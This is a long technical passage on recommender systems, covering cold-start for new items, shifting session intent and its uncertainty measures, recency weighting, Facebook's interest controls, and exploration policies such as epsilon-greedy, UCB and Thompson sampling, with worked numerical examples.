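Meta-learning can prepare a model for new items as well as new users, but adapting the model to each item separately is too slow for a service with constant uploads. In *Online Item Cold-Start Recommendation with Popularity-Aware Meta-Learning*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead group items into five popularity levels and adapt the model to each level in advance. They also make extra training examples by combining recent responses to popular items with the representations those items had when they were new.

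On three public datasets, NDCG@10 for the least popular items was 19% to 63% higher than with the best competing method. For popular films the gain was 11%. The test ranked possible users for each item, and films counted as "cold" could have up to about 50 interactions, so the results are weak evidence about items with none. In a live test on a large commercial service, the rate at which users liked videos was 60% higher than with ordinary periodic updates, but Luo and colleagues do not report the effect on overall engagement.

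### Better prediction or deliberate exposure

Airbnb tried both remedies. It first gave new listings a fixed ranking boost, which increased their first-page impressions by 8.5% without changing total bookings. The engineers could measure the immediate loss of relevance but not the later benefit of a larger inventory, so teams could not agree on how large the boost should be. The right size also depended on local supply and demand, so setting it properly would have taken thousands of parameters.

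They then estimated the missing engagement features by averaging those of nearby listings for the same number of guests. New listings' first-page impressions and bookings both rose by 14%, and total bookings rose by 0.38%. Better prediction thus gave new listings more exposure than the boost had.

However, two new flats in the same street, for the same number of guests, get the same estimated engagement even if one is much better. Only guests' responses can reveal a difference that the listings don't show. Pinterest therefore still gives items with few impressions an exploration bonus. In search, it scales the bonus by relevance so that unrelated Pins don't benefit. Reducing bias first lets a new item reach users with a smaller bonus.

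A recommender can also drop a good item because it showed the item to the wrong people. Suppose 5% of a music service's listeners are jazz fans, who play a new jazz track 40% of the time when it is recommended, while everyone else plays it 1% of the time. If the service recommends the track to random listeners, they will play it about 3% of the time, and a rule that retires items below 4% would eventually drop it.

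*Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce such mismatches on a short-video service at Google. The system withholds a new video from a user if the user's predicted satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below the video's estimated average. For a video with an average of 30% and evidence equivalent to 100 impressions, the cutoff is about 21%. In a live test, exploration used 20% fewer impressions, and the number of videos available to recommend grew by 10%. The rule depends on accurate predictions of satisfaction. If the model is wrong about who likes jazz, the system will withhold a new jazz track from people who would have enjoyed it.

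## Handling sessions in which intent is unclear or changing

A volatile session can come from someone with years of history, but that history may describe needs the person no longer has. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of someone whose friend is having tests for a serious illness. For two weeks, this person reads everything about the illness and watches videos about it. The results are reassuring and both of them move on, but the feed may keep recommending content about the illness because the person's earlier activity showed interest in it.

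### Why a long history can mislead

A user's interest in an illness can be real but temporary. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) traces preferences through dated records of real behaviour. It separates lasting tastes from interests tied to a trip, a purchase or a medical consultation, which may expire when the situation ends.

A change of task has a similar effect. *Agentic Waterfall* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who has just bought a camera and wants advice on photographing a football match, but whose history still consists of camera comparisons. On a shared account, a father's jazz and a daughter's children's songs form one profile that describes neither person. Moods and news events also matter. People may watch a disaster video to the end because it frightens them or because they want to check whether it is true, and Trattner notes that watch time can't reliably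 separate these reasons from enjoyment.

However, old records are not always out of date. *S2-CAR* (Guo, Bisht and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may return to an interest after a long pause or switch interests within one short visit. A fixed rule, such as starting a new session after 30 minutes without activity, gets both cases wrong.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a team trains two models on the same log and asks each whether a visitor wants football or cooking. If a model gives football a probability of p, the entropy of its forecast is

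H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 bits when the forecast is certain and 1 bit when it is 50/50. The models' disagreement is the entropy of their average forecast minus the average entropy of their individual forecasts.

| | Football, model 1 | Football, model 2 | Average forecast | Entropy of average forecast | Average of separate entropies | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
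| Models agree | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Models disagree | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

Researchers call the uncertainty data (or aleatoric) uncertainty when the models all predict that several choices are plausible. Differing predictions indicate model (or epistemic) uncertainty, because at least one model is wrong and more evidence could show which.

The average forecast is 50% whether the models disagree or both predict 50%, but the team learns more from the visitor's choice when they disagree. Suppose the team initially trusts both models equally, and the visitor chooses football. If the first model gave football a 90% chance and the second gave it 10%, the first now has a 90% chance of being the right one, and the forecast for the next similar visit rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If both models predicted 50%, the forecast stays at 50%.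 More visits of the same kind won't help in that case, but the team can still ask the visitor, because the answer is information that neither model had.

Agreement does not prove that the models are right, since they may all have copied the same habit of the old recommender.

A team can obtain several models by training the same one from different random starting points. Randomly switching off parts of the user's representation and repeating the prediction takes less computation. For language models, *Uncertainty Quantification and Decomposition for LLM-based Recommendation* (2025) varies the prompt instead, to separate uncertainty caused by the prompt's wording from uncertainty caused by the difficulty of the recommendation.

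For ranked lists, the uncertainty of individual scores can be misleading. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Are Recommenders Self-Aware?*, calculate how likely it is that the top items belong in the order shown. If two items have average scores s₁ and s₂ with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, then

P(item 1 ranks above item 2) = Φ((s₁ − s₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Scores of 0.8 and 0.7 with standard deviations of 0.05 give a probability of 92%. Scores of 0.8 and 0.5 with standard deviations of 0.1 give 98%, so the order is more certain even though each score is less so.

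In two synthetic tests, this list-level uncertainty correlated with accuracy at −0.23 and −0.30, while the sum of the items' variances had almost no correlation with it (0.03 and 0.02). Lower list uncertainty also went with higher accuracy on six real datasets. But a correlation of −0.30 explains only 9% of the variation in accuracy, too little to identify which individual sessions will get inaccurate recommendations.

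### Diagnostics for volatile sessions

A team can monitor four quantities.

| Diagnostic | What a high value suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average forecast | Several topics are plausible for this visit | Varied but stable tastes also raise it |
| Disagreement between models | The log contains little evidence about visits like this | Models trained on one log can share a mistake |
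| Gap between long-term and session-only predictions | The visit departs from the person's history | After one click, the session-only model is mostly guessing |
| Loss of accuracy after a detected shift | The recommender adapts too slowly | Behaviour after a shift may be harder for any method to predict |

A session-only model uses only the interactions in the current visit. *Compositions of Variant Experts for Integrating Short-Term and Long-Term Preferences* (2025) gives the example of GRU4Rec, a neural network that processes the session's items in order. The disagreement formula also measures the gap between a session-only model and a long-term model. For two distributions, the formula is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical forecasts to 1 for forecasts with no overlap.

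The same measure can detect a shift over time. *Continual Graph Memory for Adaptive Recommendation under Intent Drift* (2026) compares the average topics of the 20 sessions before a boundary with those of the 20 sessions after it, then scores the recommender before the shift, immediately afterwards and later. In its shopping data, the divergence was 1.000 between food and electronics and 0.979 between electronics and clothing. These sessions were arranged in blocks by category and had no lasting user identities, so the test is more like a news event changing everyone's behaviour than one person changing their mind.

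Sparse data can make stable preferences appear to change. In *MEMOIR* (2026), Bae reports an average divergence of 0.795 between the categories of products that Amazon users reviewed in adjacent active months, and concludes that preferences change a great deal. But someone who always likes two categories equally and buys one product a month would have an average divergence of 0.5, because each comparison is equally likely to give 0 or 1.

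To measure accuracy after a shift, the team should detect the shift using only events before the item being tested. Otherwise it will select cases the model predicted poorly. Testing a structural baseline on the same sessions shows whether those sessions were simply harder to predict. The team can also ask people to rate the recommendations. *PaperFlow* (2026), which recommends research papers, has a separate human rating for periods when interests are changing. Raters judge, among other things, whether the recommendations balance old and new interests reasonably.

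### What separate scores reveal

Bae divided about 99,000 Amazon users by a drift score that combined changes in category, changes in average rating and the share of products new to the user. The high-drift and low-drift groups each contained a quarter of the users. The table gives NDCG@10 for ranking the correct product against 999 sampled alternatives.

| Model | Low drift | Medium drift | High drift |
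|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.0478 | 0.0565 | 0.0623 |
| UniSRec, which uses product descriptions | 0.0703 | 0.0610 | 0.0612 |
| MEMOIR, which summarises each month with a language model | 0.0714 | 0.0578 | 0.0653 |

UniSRec beat SASRec by 47% among low-drift users but scored slightly lower among high-drift users. The overall averages, 0.0641 for UniSRec and 0.0543 for SASRec, do not show this difference. High drift did not make prediction harder for every model, since SASRec had its best score in that group. MEMOIR is designed to capture how preferences evolve, yet removing its division into months lowered its overall score by only 1.6%. Bae could not explain why MEMOIR did better at the two extremes of drift.

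These groups describe changes over months. Luo and colleagues built a test that more closely resembles volatile sessions, using real content and simulated users. It included ten pairs of users. The two users in each pair had different goals, but at first they saw and did exactly the same things, and they never said what they wanted. Another twenty users revised a request partway through, for instance by narrowing it or switching tasks.

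Huawei's recommender uses a language model to interpret requests and browsing, record the user's goals and choose content. A language model that was given each user's goal rated the top five items from 0 to 3. The table shows the sum of these ratings, with lower-ranked items counting less, and the maximum is 8.85.

| Version | Ambiguous browsing, no requests | Revised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 7.20 | 8.40 |
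| Without browsing history | 4.41 | 8.35 |
| Without stated requests | 6.26 | 6.96 |
| Without updates to the stored record | 6.25 | 8.33 |
| Best competing system | 7.03 | 8.04 |

Browsing history mattered a great deal when users said nothing, but hardly at all when they stated their wishes. The sizes of the effects are uncertain, though. Removing requests lowered the score by 0.94 even for users who had made none. Luo and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the full system carried its record from one test point to the next, while the reduced versions rebuilt theirs each time. Blocking updates to the record lowered the score by almost the same amount (0.95), so the experiment does not show that the updates helped. The same language model served as the judge and ran inside every system that used a language model, and no real people took part.

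*MIDA* (2026) found that leading session-based models predicted the next item less accurately in longer sessions, even though they had more clicks to work with. It attributes the drop to many models giving too much weight to the latest item and losing track of the user's other interests. Long sessions may also be inherently less predictable.

### Session-only models and recency weighting

A session-only model has no record of earlier visits, so it won't base recommendations on an illness the user had last month. But it also loses information about lasting tastes, and at the start of a visit it has as little information about a regular user as about a newcomer. Many designs therefore combine session data with long-term history. *SLSREC* (2026), for instance, has separate components for long-term and short-term interests, and a third that sets the weight of each.

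Recency weighting keeps the whole history but gives older events less weight. With a half-life of h days, an event's weight halves every h days. Suppose that for two weeks, half of what the person in Trattner's example reads is about the illness, and that they read nothing about it before or after.

| Half-life | Share of profile at the end of the two weeks | Share two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
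| 3 days | 48% | 2% |
| 30 days | 14% | 10% |

With a short half-life, the illness dominates the profile while the user is worried, then drops out quickly. With a long half-life, the profile reacts less, but the topic stays in the feed longer. In practice, the interest may fade more slowly than in the table, because each new story about the illness can attract another click.

Guo and colleagues tested how much SASRec depends on recent events by deleting half the items from one part of each person's history. Deleting recent items lowered accuracy, and the drop was larger for longer histories. Deleting items from the middle improved accuracy for some users. This supports giving recent events more weight, but only for predicting logged events, which may partly reflect how the old recommender's suggestions changed after recent clicks.

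Their own method replaces the fixed time gap with a decay that depends on what the person was doing. Roughly,

remaining interest = exp(−δ × time since the last item),

and a new segment starts when the remainder falls below a threshold. The decay rate δ depends on the latest change of category and on how varied the person's history is. With a threshold of 0.5, a rate of 0.1 per hour would allow a pause of about seven hours, while a rate of 2 per hour would allow only 21 minutes. The complete method beat 13 others on film, shopping and gaming data.

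*Preference-Drift-Aware Subsequence Learning and Hierarchical Context Fusion for Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation* (2026) also divides long histories into coherent parts. On KuaiRec, this raised NDCG@20 by 13.1% over the same sequence model without the division. That figure is an average over all test cases, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from people whose interests had changed.

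### Does fast adaptation over-read noise?

One click may be an accident, so a system that adapts immediately will sometimes abandon a good profile. How much evidence it needs before adapting depends on how often users really depart from their profiles.

Suppose a man's daughter makes 10% of the visits to his music account. Children's songs are 60% of the songs she chooses and 10% of the songs he chooses. Before anyone picks a song, the odds that she is the listener are 1 to 9. Each children's song multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6.

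| Songs chosen so far | Probability that the daughter is listening |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One children's song | 40% |
| Two children's songs | 80% |
| Three children's songs | 96% |
| Two children's songs, then one other song | 64% |

After one children's song, the father is still the more likely listener, so it is too early to switch the whole queue. After the third, leaving the queue as it is would be a worse mistake than switching it. This calculation assumes that the listener chose each song independently. If the service queued the second and third songs, they are much weaker evidence, because the father might have let them play too.

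The objection therefore holds for single clicks but does not justify ignoring repeated ones. *PersonaMem-v3* likewise treats isolated contradictions as noise and repeated ones as a possible change. A service can also limit the damage from a wrong guess by changing only the current session at first and updating the long-term profile if the new interest returns on later visits.

### Mixed lists and questions

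When two intents are plausible, a list can cover both. Suppose a screen shows five items, and each item on the right topic has a 30% chance of appealing to the visitor, while items on the wrong topic have no chance.

| Probability of football | List | Chance that at least one item appeals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Five football | 42% |
| 50% | Three football, two cooking | 58% |
| 90% | Five football | 75% |
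| 90% | Four football, one cooking | 71% |

When two intents are equally likely, the mixed list is much more likely to contain something useful, even though both lists have an expected 0.75 appealing items. When one intent is 90% likely, mixing does slight harm. A service that adds variety to every list will therefore make some recommendations worse when it is already confident of the visitor's intent. The evidence for mixed lists is mostly indirect. *MIDA* and Guo and colleagues represent several interests at once, but they test whether the model predicts the next item, not whether visitors prefer a list that covers several needs.

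Asking people what they want can resolve unclear intent faster, but it interrupts them. It makes most sense when entropy is high and the list is too short to cover the plausible intents. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, the full system scored 8.52 immediately after users revised their requests, compared with 8.10 for a competing system, ClawRec. When the request specified a format, such as short videos, all five items matched it in 39 of 40 cases, compared with 34 for ClawRec. These simulated users stated their wishes clearly and unprompted, which real visitors may not do.

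### Facebook's controls and the limits of a reset

On October 13, 2026, Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe in their own words what they want to see. Users can also add topics to or remove them from a list of interests the system has inferred. After someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask a follow-up question. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Meta's promise that "your recommendations will update in real time". According to Trattner, Meta says recommendations can change within the same session and that it combines the instructions with existing signals.

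It remains unclear what happens when later behaviour contradicts an instruction. Suppose a system treats "fewer disaster videos" as 20 imaginary refusals, just as a starting estimate for a new user can be treated as imaginary responses. The person then watches three disaster videos sent by friends. The estimated interest rises from 0 to 3/23, or 13%, and the topic returns if the system's threshold is 10%. A system that treats the instruction as a rule would keep the topic out. Meta has not said in its announcement which approach Facebook's controls more closely resemble.

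Some controls are temporary. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that Facebook gives a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period. On Threads, "Dear Algo" requests last three days, according to PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. A short duration suits someone following a sports final, but someone who never wants to see posts about an illness again would have to keep repeating the request.

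A reset is the most drastic response. Trattner explains that Instagram's reset starts personalising again from later interactions. It therefore discards lasting tastes along with the passing interest, and leaves the recommender with much the same problem that a new user poses. The recommender can also still infer the unwanted interest again.

Trattner would instead let people suspend one inferred interest and keep the rest. An explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the person deliberately changes it, while a "show less" request could still adapt to behaviour. People should be able to search for a paused topic without cancelling the pause. A service could test these controls by checking whether a paused topic returns early, and whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often than in a suitable baseline.

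## Choosing and running an exploration policy

Recommenders have little evidence about new users, new items and volatile sessions, and a system that always shows the item with the highest predicted score may never collect enough. Even if people would click a new item 6% of the time, twice as often as the current best item, there is a 29% chance that its first 20 impressions bring no clicks. A system that relies on this record will stop showing the item and never collect the data that would correct its estimate.

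An exploration policy is a rule for when to show something other than the top-scoring item and how to choose it. Researchers call the methods below bandit algorithms, after the problem of a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") while paying to play them.

### A small random share: epsilon-greedy

Epsilon-greedy shows the top-scoring item with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from the n eligible items. It has two versions with slightly different propensities.

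| Random pick | Propensity of the top item | Propensity of each other item |
|---|---|---|
| May also land on the top item | 1 − ε + ε/n | ε/n |
| Excludes the top item | 1 − ε | ε/(n − 1) |

*ε-BMC* (2020), a reinforcement-learning paper, uses the first version, while *PinDCO* (2026), Pinterest's system for choosing between versions of an advertisement, uses the second. With ε = 0.1 and ten items, the lower propensity is 0.0100 or 0.0111, depending on the version. A team that assumes the wrong version could therefore give a rare item a weight of 100 instead of 90 in off-policy evaluation. The log must also include the set of eligible items, since n can change between requests. *OptiCover* (Guy, Uguroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Airbnb system that picks cover photos for listings and explores with ε = 0.1. The system stores the candidate photos alongside the one it showed.

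The method works with any ranking model. Pinterest's engineers chose it because of production limits on serving cost, latency and monitoring. It also produces the best data for later analysis, because the propensities are known exactly and every eligible item has a nonzero propensity.

Its weakness is that it ignores what the system already knows. If 5% of a million impressions go to 1,000 items at random, each item gets about 50, whether it is new or has long performed poorly. Fifty impressions produce an average of one click for an item with a 2% click rate and two for an item with a 4% rate, too few to tell the items apart.

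A constant ε also keeps losing clicks after the system has learned enough. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), ε should shrink roughly as (n/T)^(1/3) for n items and T impressions, apart from a logarithmic factor. With eight times as many impressions, ε should be about half as large. That result assumes a fixed set of items, so a service that adds new ones every day can't let ε fall to zero.

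### Upper confidence bounds

An upper confidence bound (UCB) policy ranks items by how good they could plausibly be. The classic count-based version gives item i a score of

estimated click rate + √(2 ln t / nᵢ),

where t is the total number of impressions and nᵢ is the item's own. The second term is an exploration bonus that shrinks as the item gathers impressions.

This formula allows for any outcome between 0 and 1, so its bonus is much too large when clicks are rare. Suppose the incumbent (the best item so far) has a 3% click rate over 10,000 impressions, and a new item has no clicks from 20. The new item's bonus is 96 percentage points, against 4 for the incumbent. Even if nobody ever clicks the new item, it will rank first for about 3,500 impressions. An exact 95% upper bound on its click rate would fall below 3% after 99 impressions without a click. In practice, teams multiply the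 bonus by a tuned constant or use a bound designed for rare events.

#### Bonuses that depend on the person

An item may have a lot of data from one kind of user and none from another. LinUCB, from *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), handles this by fitting a linear model for each item.

1. Describe the situation by a list of numbers, x.
2. For each item, keep a matrix A, which is the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over the item's impressions, and a vector b, which is the sum of each response times x.
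3. Estimate the item's weights as θ = A⁻¹b.
4. Show the item with the highest value of θᵀx + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x), where α sets the amount of exploration.

If x is (1, 0) for students and (0, 1) for parents, an item with 99 impressions among students and none among parents has a bonus of 0.1α for students and α for parents. So the system will still try it on parents.

Preferences are seldom linear in the raw features. A common extension is to train a neural network to predict responses, use the outputs of its last hidden layer as x, and apply the same formula. Pinterest saw a further gain on live traffic when it switched from a count-based bonus to one based on the model's uncertainty. *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (2026) describes other neural methods, including EE-Net, which trains a second network to predict how much an item might gain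 relative to the first network's estimate.

The last-layer method can fail without warning. If the network maps an unusual new item to nearly the same numbers as a familiar one, the bonus will be small even though nobody knows how people will respond. These numbers also change whenever the network is retrained, so the team has to rebuild A each time.

UCB policies always show the item with the highest score, so every propensity is 1 or 0 and reweighting is impossible unless the service adds some random traffic. They also depend on fast updates, because the same new item is shown for every similar request until the counts change.

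### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling chooses each item with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. For clicks, it usually describes each item's unknown click rate by a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b), and a and b act like counts of imaginary clicks and non-clicks.

1. Give each new item a starting distribution, the prior Beta(a, b).
2. After s clicks and f impressions without a click, update it to Beta(a + s, b + f).
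3. For each request, draw one rate at random from every item's distribution.
4. Show the item with the highest draw.

A little-known item has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and is shown. As evidence accumulates, the distribution narrows and the item is shown either often or hardly ever.

An item's propensity is the probability that its draw is the highest. The system doesn't calculate this probability when it chooses, which makes the amount of exploration hard to control or measure, as Chen and Hegde (2025) point out in *Where to Explore*. A team can estimate propensities by storing the distributions behind each choice and repeating the draws many times. In 1,000 repeats, an item with a propensity of 0.1% has a 37% chance of never winning, which would make its estimated propensity zero. Items that did badly early on also almost stop appearing in the log, so later evaluations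 have little data on them.

Large neural models do not provide a distribution to sample from, so engineers have to approximate one. *Deep Bayesian Bandits* (2020) does this for display advertising and reports a gain in a live test.

### Choosing the prior

Software often starts every new item with Beta(1, 1), a uniform prior that treats all click rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Its mean is 50%, which is very optimistic if a typical new item has a click rate of 2%. The table compares it with two priors that have a mean of 2%. An item's share is the chance that its draw exceeds an incumbent's known click rate of 3%.

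| Prior | Estimate at the start | Share at the start | Estimate after 20 impressions, no clicks | Share after 20 impressions, no clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 97% | 4.5% | 53% |
| Beta(1, 49) | 2% | 22% | 1.4% | 12% |
| Beta(20, 980) | 2% | 2% | 2.0% | 2% |

With the uniform prior, the new item still has a higher estimate than the incumbent after 20 failures, and it is chosen in more than half of the draws. With Beta(1, 49), the new item gets a reasonable trial and is then shown less often.

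Beta(20, 980) has the same mean but the weight of 1,000 impressions, so good items get too few impressions. An item with a true rate of 6% gets about 20 impressions and perhaps one click in its first 1,000 opportunities, which raises its estimate to only 2.1%. It would need about 330 impressions at its true rate to overtake the incumbent, compared with 17 under Beta(1, 49). The prior's spread therefore has to match how much the true rates of new items vary, and so does the weight N that Pinterest gives its predictions.

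The app store in *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) deliberately gives new advertisers an optimistic prior, with a relatively high mean, so that they can win auctions and reveal their quality. Of those who began bidding in the first week of the data, 80% received at least 100 impressions within six months and 20% received more than 1,000. Before Pinterest built its model for predicting the appeal of new Pins, Gudmundsson and colleagues instead used Thompson sampling with a prior based on engagement with the provider's other content.

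### Roblox's dynamic priors

A poor prior does the most harm when responses reach the system late. Roblox, an online gaming platform, uses Thompson sampling to choose thumbnail images for games. Its data arrive three to seven hours late, so the prior alone determines how much traffic a new thumbnail gets until the first update.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, derive the prior from the share they want the new thumbnail to have.

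1. Take the best current thumbnail's success rate p and its number of impressions N.
2. Give the new thumbnail a prior worth rN impressions, where r is a small fraction such as 0.1.
3. Choose the prior mean q so that the new thumbnail's draw beats the incumbent's with probability ε.

They add the same imaginary impressions to the incumbent's record, which makes its mean μ = (p + rq)/(1 + r). If both distributions are roughly normal, with variances σ₁² for the new thumbnail and σ₂² for the incumbent, q has to satisfy

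(q − μ) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) = Φ⁻¹(ε),

where Φ⁻¹(ε) is the standard normal quantile, or −1.28 for ε = 10%. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation for q. With p = 3%, N = 10,000 and r = 0.1, the prior mean is about 2.3% for a target of 10% and 2.0% for a target of 3%.

Simulated draws for 800 combinations of settings missed the target by less than 0.01 on average. That is accurate enough for a target of 0.10, but the smallest target was only 0.01. The target applies to each new thumbnail separately, so if ten arrive together with a target of 0.10 each, the incumbent keeps only about a third of the traffic.

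#### The simulations

Zhao and colleagues simulated five items with success rates of 5% to 9% over ten batches of 10,000 impressions. In the fifth batch, they added a new item with a success rate of 1%. The best dynamic prior produced 8,798 successes, 9.5% more than the uniform prior's 8,034.

Batching explains nearly all of this gap. Under a uniform prior, the new item beats a 9% incumbent in about 91% of draws. It therefore receives about 9,100 impressions before the first update, losing 0.08 successes on each, or 728 in total. A much simpler rule gave the new item 3% of traffic for one batch and then returned to ordinary Thompson sampling. It produced 8,762 successes, which is within the margin of error of the best dynamic prior's result. Because the new item was always bad, the simulations do not test whether a cautious prior delays the discovery of good items.

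#### The live experiment

The 20-day live experiment randomly assigned whole games to three versions. The main measure was the share of impressions that led to a play session longer than a set threshold. "Regretted" impressions went to thumbnails other than the eventual winner.

| Version | Change in qualified plays | p-value | Regretted impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system: erase all history, restart with Beta(1, 1) | – | – | 64.1% |
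| Dynamic prior, 3% target | +0.20% | 0.034 | 52.1% |
| Dynamic prior, 10% target | +0.19% | 0.016 | 50.6% |

The existing system discarded the records of all the old thumbnails whenever a new one arrived, while the dynamic versions kept them. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the prior and how much from keeping the records. A fourth version that kept the old records and gave the new thumbnail a Beta(1, 1) prior would have separated the two effects.

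The comparison between the 3% and 10% targets is cleaner. New thumbnails became the winner in 71.65% of cases with the 3% target and 71.73% with the 10% target, so the lower rate was enough to find good ones. Roblox still launched the 10% version because it identified winners faster, and because game developers could barely see a 3% share on their dashboards and felt the system was neglecting their new images.

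### How much to explore when updates come in batches

Che and McInerney (2025), in *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration*, study how the rate of random recommendations should change during a short launch, such as the first week or two of a new set of films. The system updates its model only between batches of users, which vary in size.

The method simulates how much each additional random recommendation would improve later choices, then finds the schedule of exploration rates with the lowest expected regret. Regret is how far the recommendations fall short of always giving each person their best item. After each batch, it recalculates the rest of the schedule. The table gives average regret for ten new films and about 5,000 simulated users, with preferences estimated from MovieLens ratings.

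| Pattern of arrivals | Best constant ε | Random first batch, then none | Recalculated schedule | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal batches | 0.227 | 0.114 | 0.115 | 0.312 |
| Slow start (2% of users in the first batch) | 0.232 | 0.141 | 0.113 | 0.327 |
| Early spike (5%, then 35%) | 0.266 | 0.095 | 0.093 | 0.404 |

A constant ε did badly even though the researchers chose its best value in hindsight. Making the whole first batch random worked about as well as the optimised schedule when that batch was large enough to learn from. With only 500 users and a slow start, the first batch held about ten people for ten films, and randomising that whole batch gave a regret of 0.625, compared with 0.320 for the recalculated schedule.

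Thompson sampling did worst because it does not account for the launch's approaching end, so it keeps exploring when little time is left to benefit. The gap narrowed with equal batches and a longer horizon. These results come from simulations with linear preferences, but a live test at Airbnb also favoured a simpler policy. Guy and colleagues gave Thompson sampling eight weeks of earlier data and updated it daily. Throughout the 18-day test, it still chose photos with lower click rates than those chosen by a model trained offline, although the gap halved. The offline model could also judge a photo by its content, whereas Thompson sampling tracked each photo separately, so the test does not isolate the effect of the exploration rule.

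A team that needs random data for evaluation has to keep ε above some minimum, which can increase regret. In the simulations, requiring at least 5% random recommendations in every batch raised the regret of the recalculated schedule from 0.115 to 0.157 with equal batches, from 0.113 to 0.126 with a slow start, and from 0.093 to 0.130 with an early spike.

### Where to put random items

Showing a random item reduces engagement less in some positions than in others. For each row of a television streaming service's home page, Chen and Hegde measured reach (the share of sessions in which the row is visible) and the row's share of the page's engagement. They chose a position that is visible in about 10% of sessions and accounts for about 1% of engagement. They placed a row called "Something Completely Different" there and filled it uniformly at random from a pool of titles that had passed a quality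 check.

A second version scattered random titles through the personalised "Recommended for You" row. That row accounts for 20% of engagement, so random titles would take up 5% of its positions to put the same 1% of engagement at risk. Engagement rose by 0.28% with the separate row (p = 0.062) and fell by 0.13% with the scattered titles (p = 0.431). Neither change was statistically significant, so the result suggests that a low, clearly labelled row is safe but doesn't establish that it is better.

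The service then used responses to the random row to suggest more titles across the home page, which raised engagement by 0.94% (p < 0.001). The comparison group had no additional source of suggestions, so an extra source built from ordinary data might also have raised engagement.

Exploring only in a low position also limits later analysis, because the people who scroll that far have probably found nothing they wanted higher up. Their responses give a fair comparison between titles for people in that situation, but may not represent the other 90% of sessions. To evaluate its top row, a service needs at least a little randomized traffic there.

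### When people tire of novelty

In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) define saturation as the point where showing a person more unfamiliar content stops increasing their utility. To find it, they sort each person's recommendation lists into levels by how varied the lists are, calculate the average utility at each level, and look for the first level where it fails to rise.

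On MovieLens and the music dataset Last.fm, utility often levelled off, fluctuated or fell as variety increased. On MovieLens, people with short histories reached saturation earlier than those with long ones. If this is right, a fixed exploration rate harms new users most, who are also the users the system most needs to learn about.

The evidence is weak, however. Nobody saw these recommendations, and the variety came from differences in what four standard models happened to recommend. A main measure of utility was whether the person's next logged choice appeared in the list, but a varied list can miss that choice without tiring anyone.

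Noise could also produce the difference between people with short and long histories. Suppose each step up in variety truly raises everyone's hit rate by 2 percentage points. If the standard error of that change is 10 points for people with short histories and 2 points for people with long ones, the first step will appear to bring no gain for 42% of the first group and only 16% of the second. A service could find out by randomly assigning people to different amounts of exploration and comparing how many return. Until then, the main reason to set a lower cap on exploration for newcomers is that one bad recommendation may end their visit.

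### Floors on relevance and performance

Random exploration can fail to help people discover new categories. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of adding items from categories a person had not seen for 15 days to the video feed of Taobao, a Chinese shopping service. Randomly chosen items raised the number of newly discovered categories by 0.12% and lowered video views by 0.17%, but neither change was significant. Items that the ranking model had scored highly in the previous 30 days but that had never been shown raised the number of newly discovered categories by 3.47% and completed views by 2.62%.

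Taobao's model overestimated clicks by about 15% for unfamiliar categories, compared with 4% for familiar ones. Pinterest found the reverse for new items, so a team has to check the direction of the error on its own service. Taobao's floor admits only candidates that the old model already scored highly, so it can't correct that model's mistaken low scores or supply unbiased data.

A floor can apply to the whole policy instead of to single items. Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, require that

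P(V > C) ≥ 1 − δ,

where V is the new policy's average response, C is a minimum such as 95% of the old recommender's average, and δ is the accepted risk of falling short. They check this from the log with a cautious lower estimate based on clipped propensity weights.

In simulations with 800 old and 200 new films, the method almost always met the requirement, while standard methods often fell far below it. But the method hardly ever recommended the new films, because the log has no responses to them and they therefore add nothing to the lower estimate. A policy that gives new films 10% of impressions and otherwise copies the old recommender appears to earn only 90% of the old average, so it fails the test however good the films are. Kiyohara and colleagues therefore start with a strict floor and relax it over a few deployments, using the margin by which earlier deployments exceeded it.

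### A policy for each situation

The choices below draw on results from different services, not on a direct comparison.

| Situation | Reasonable first choice | What to record | When to change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| New user | Thompson sampling over a few broad categories, with a prior from earlier newcomers | The distributions behind each choice; whether the person returns | Newcomers leave sooner than without exploration |
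| New item | Thompson sampling with a prior fitted to past new items, or a small fixed share if updates are slow | The prior; impressions before the first update | The item proves itself, or its upper bound falls below a minimum |
| Volatile session | A list covering the plausible intents, with further tests only where models disagree | Each model's forecast | The person makes a clear choice or states a wish |
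| Need for unbiased data | A fixed random share of a qualified pool | The eligible items, the propensity and a flag for random impressions | The estimates are precise enough for the decision |

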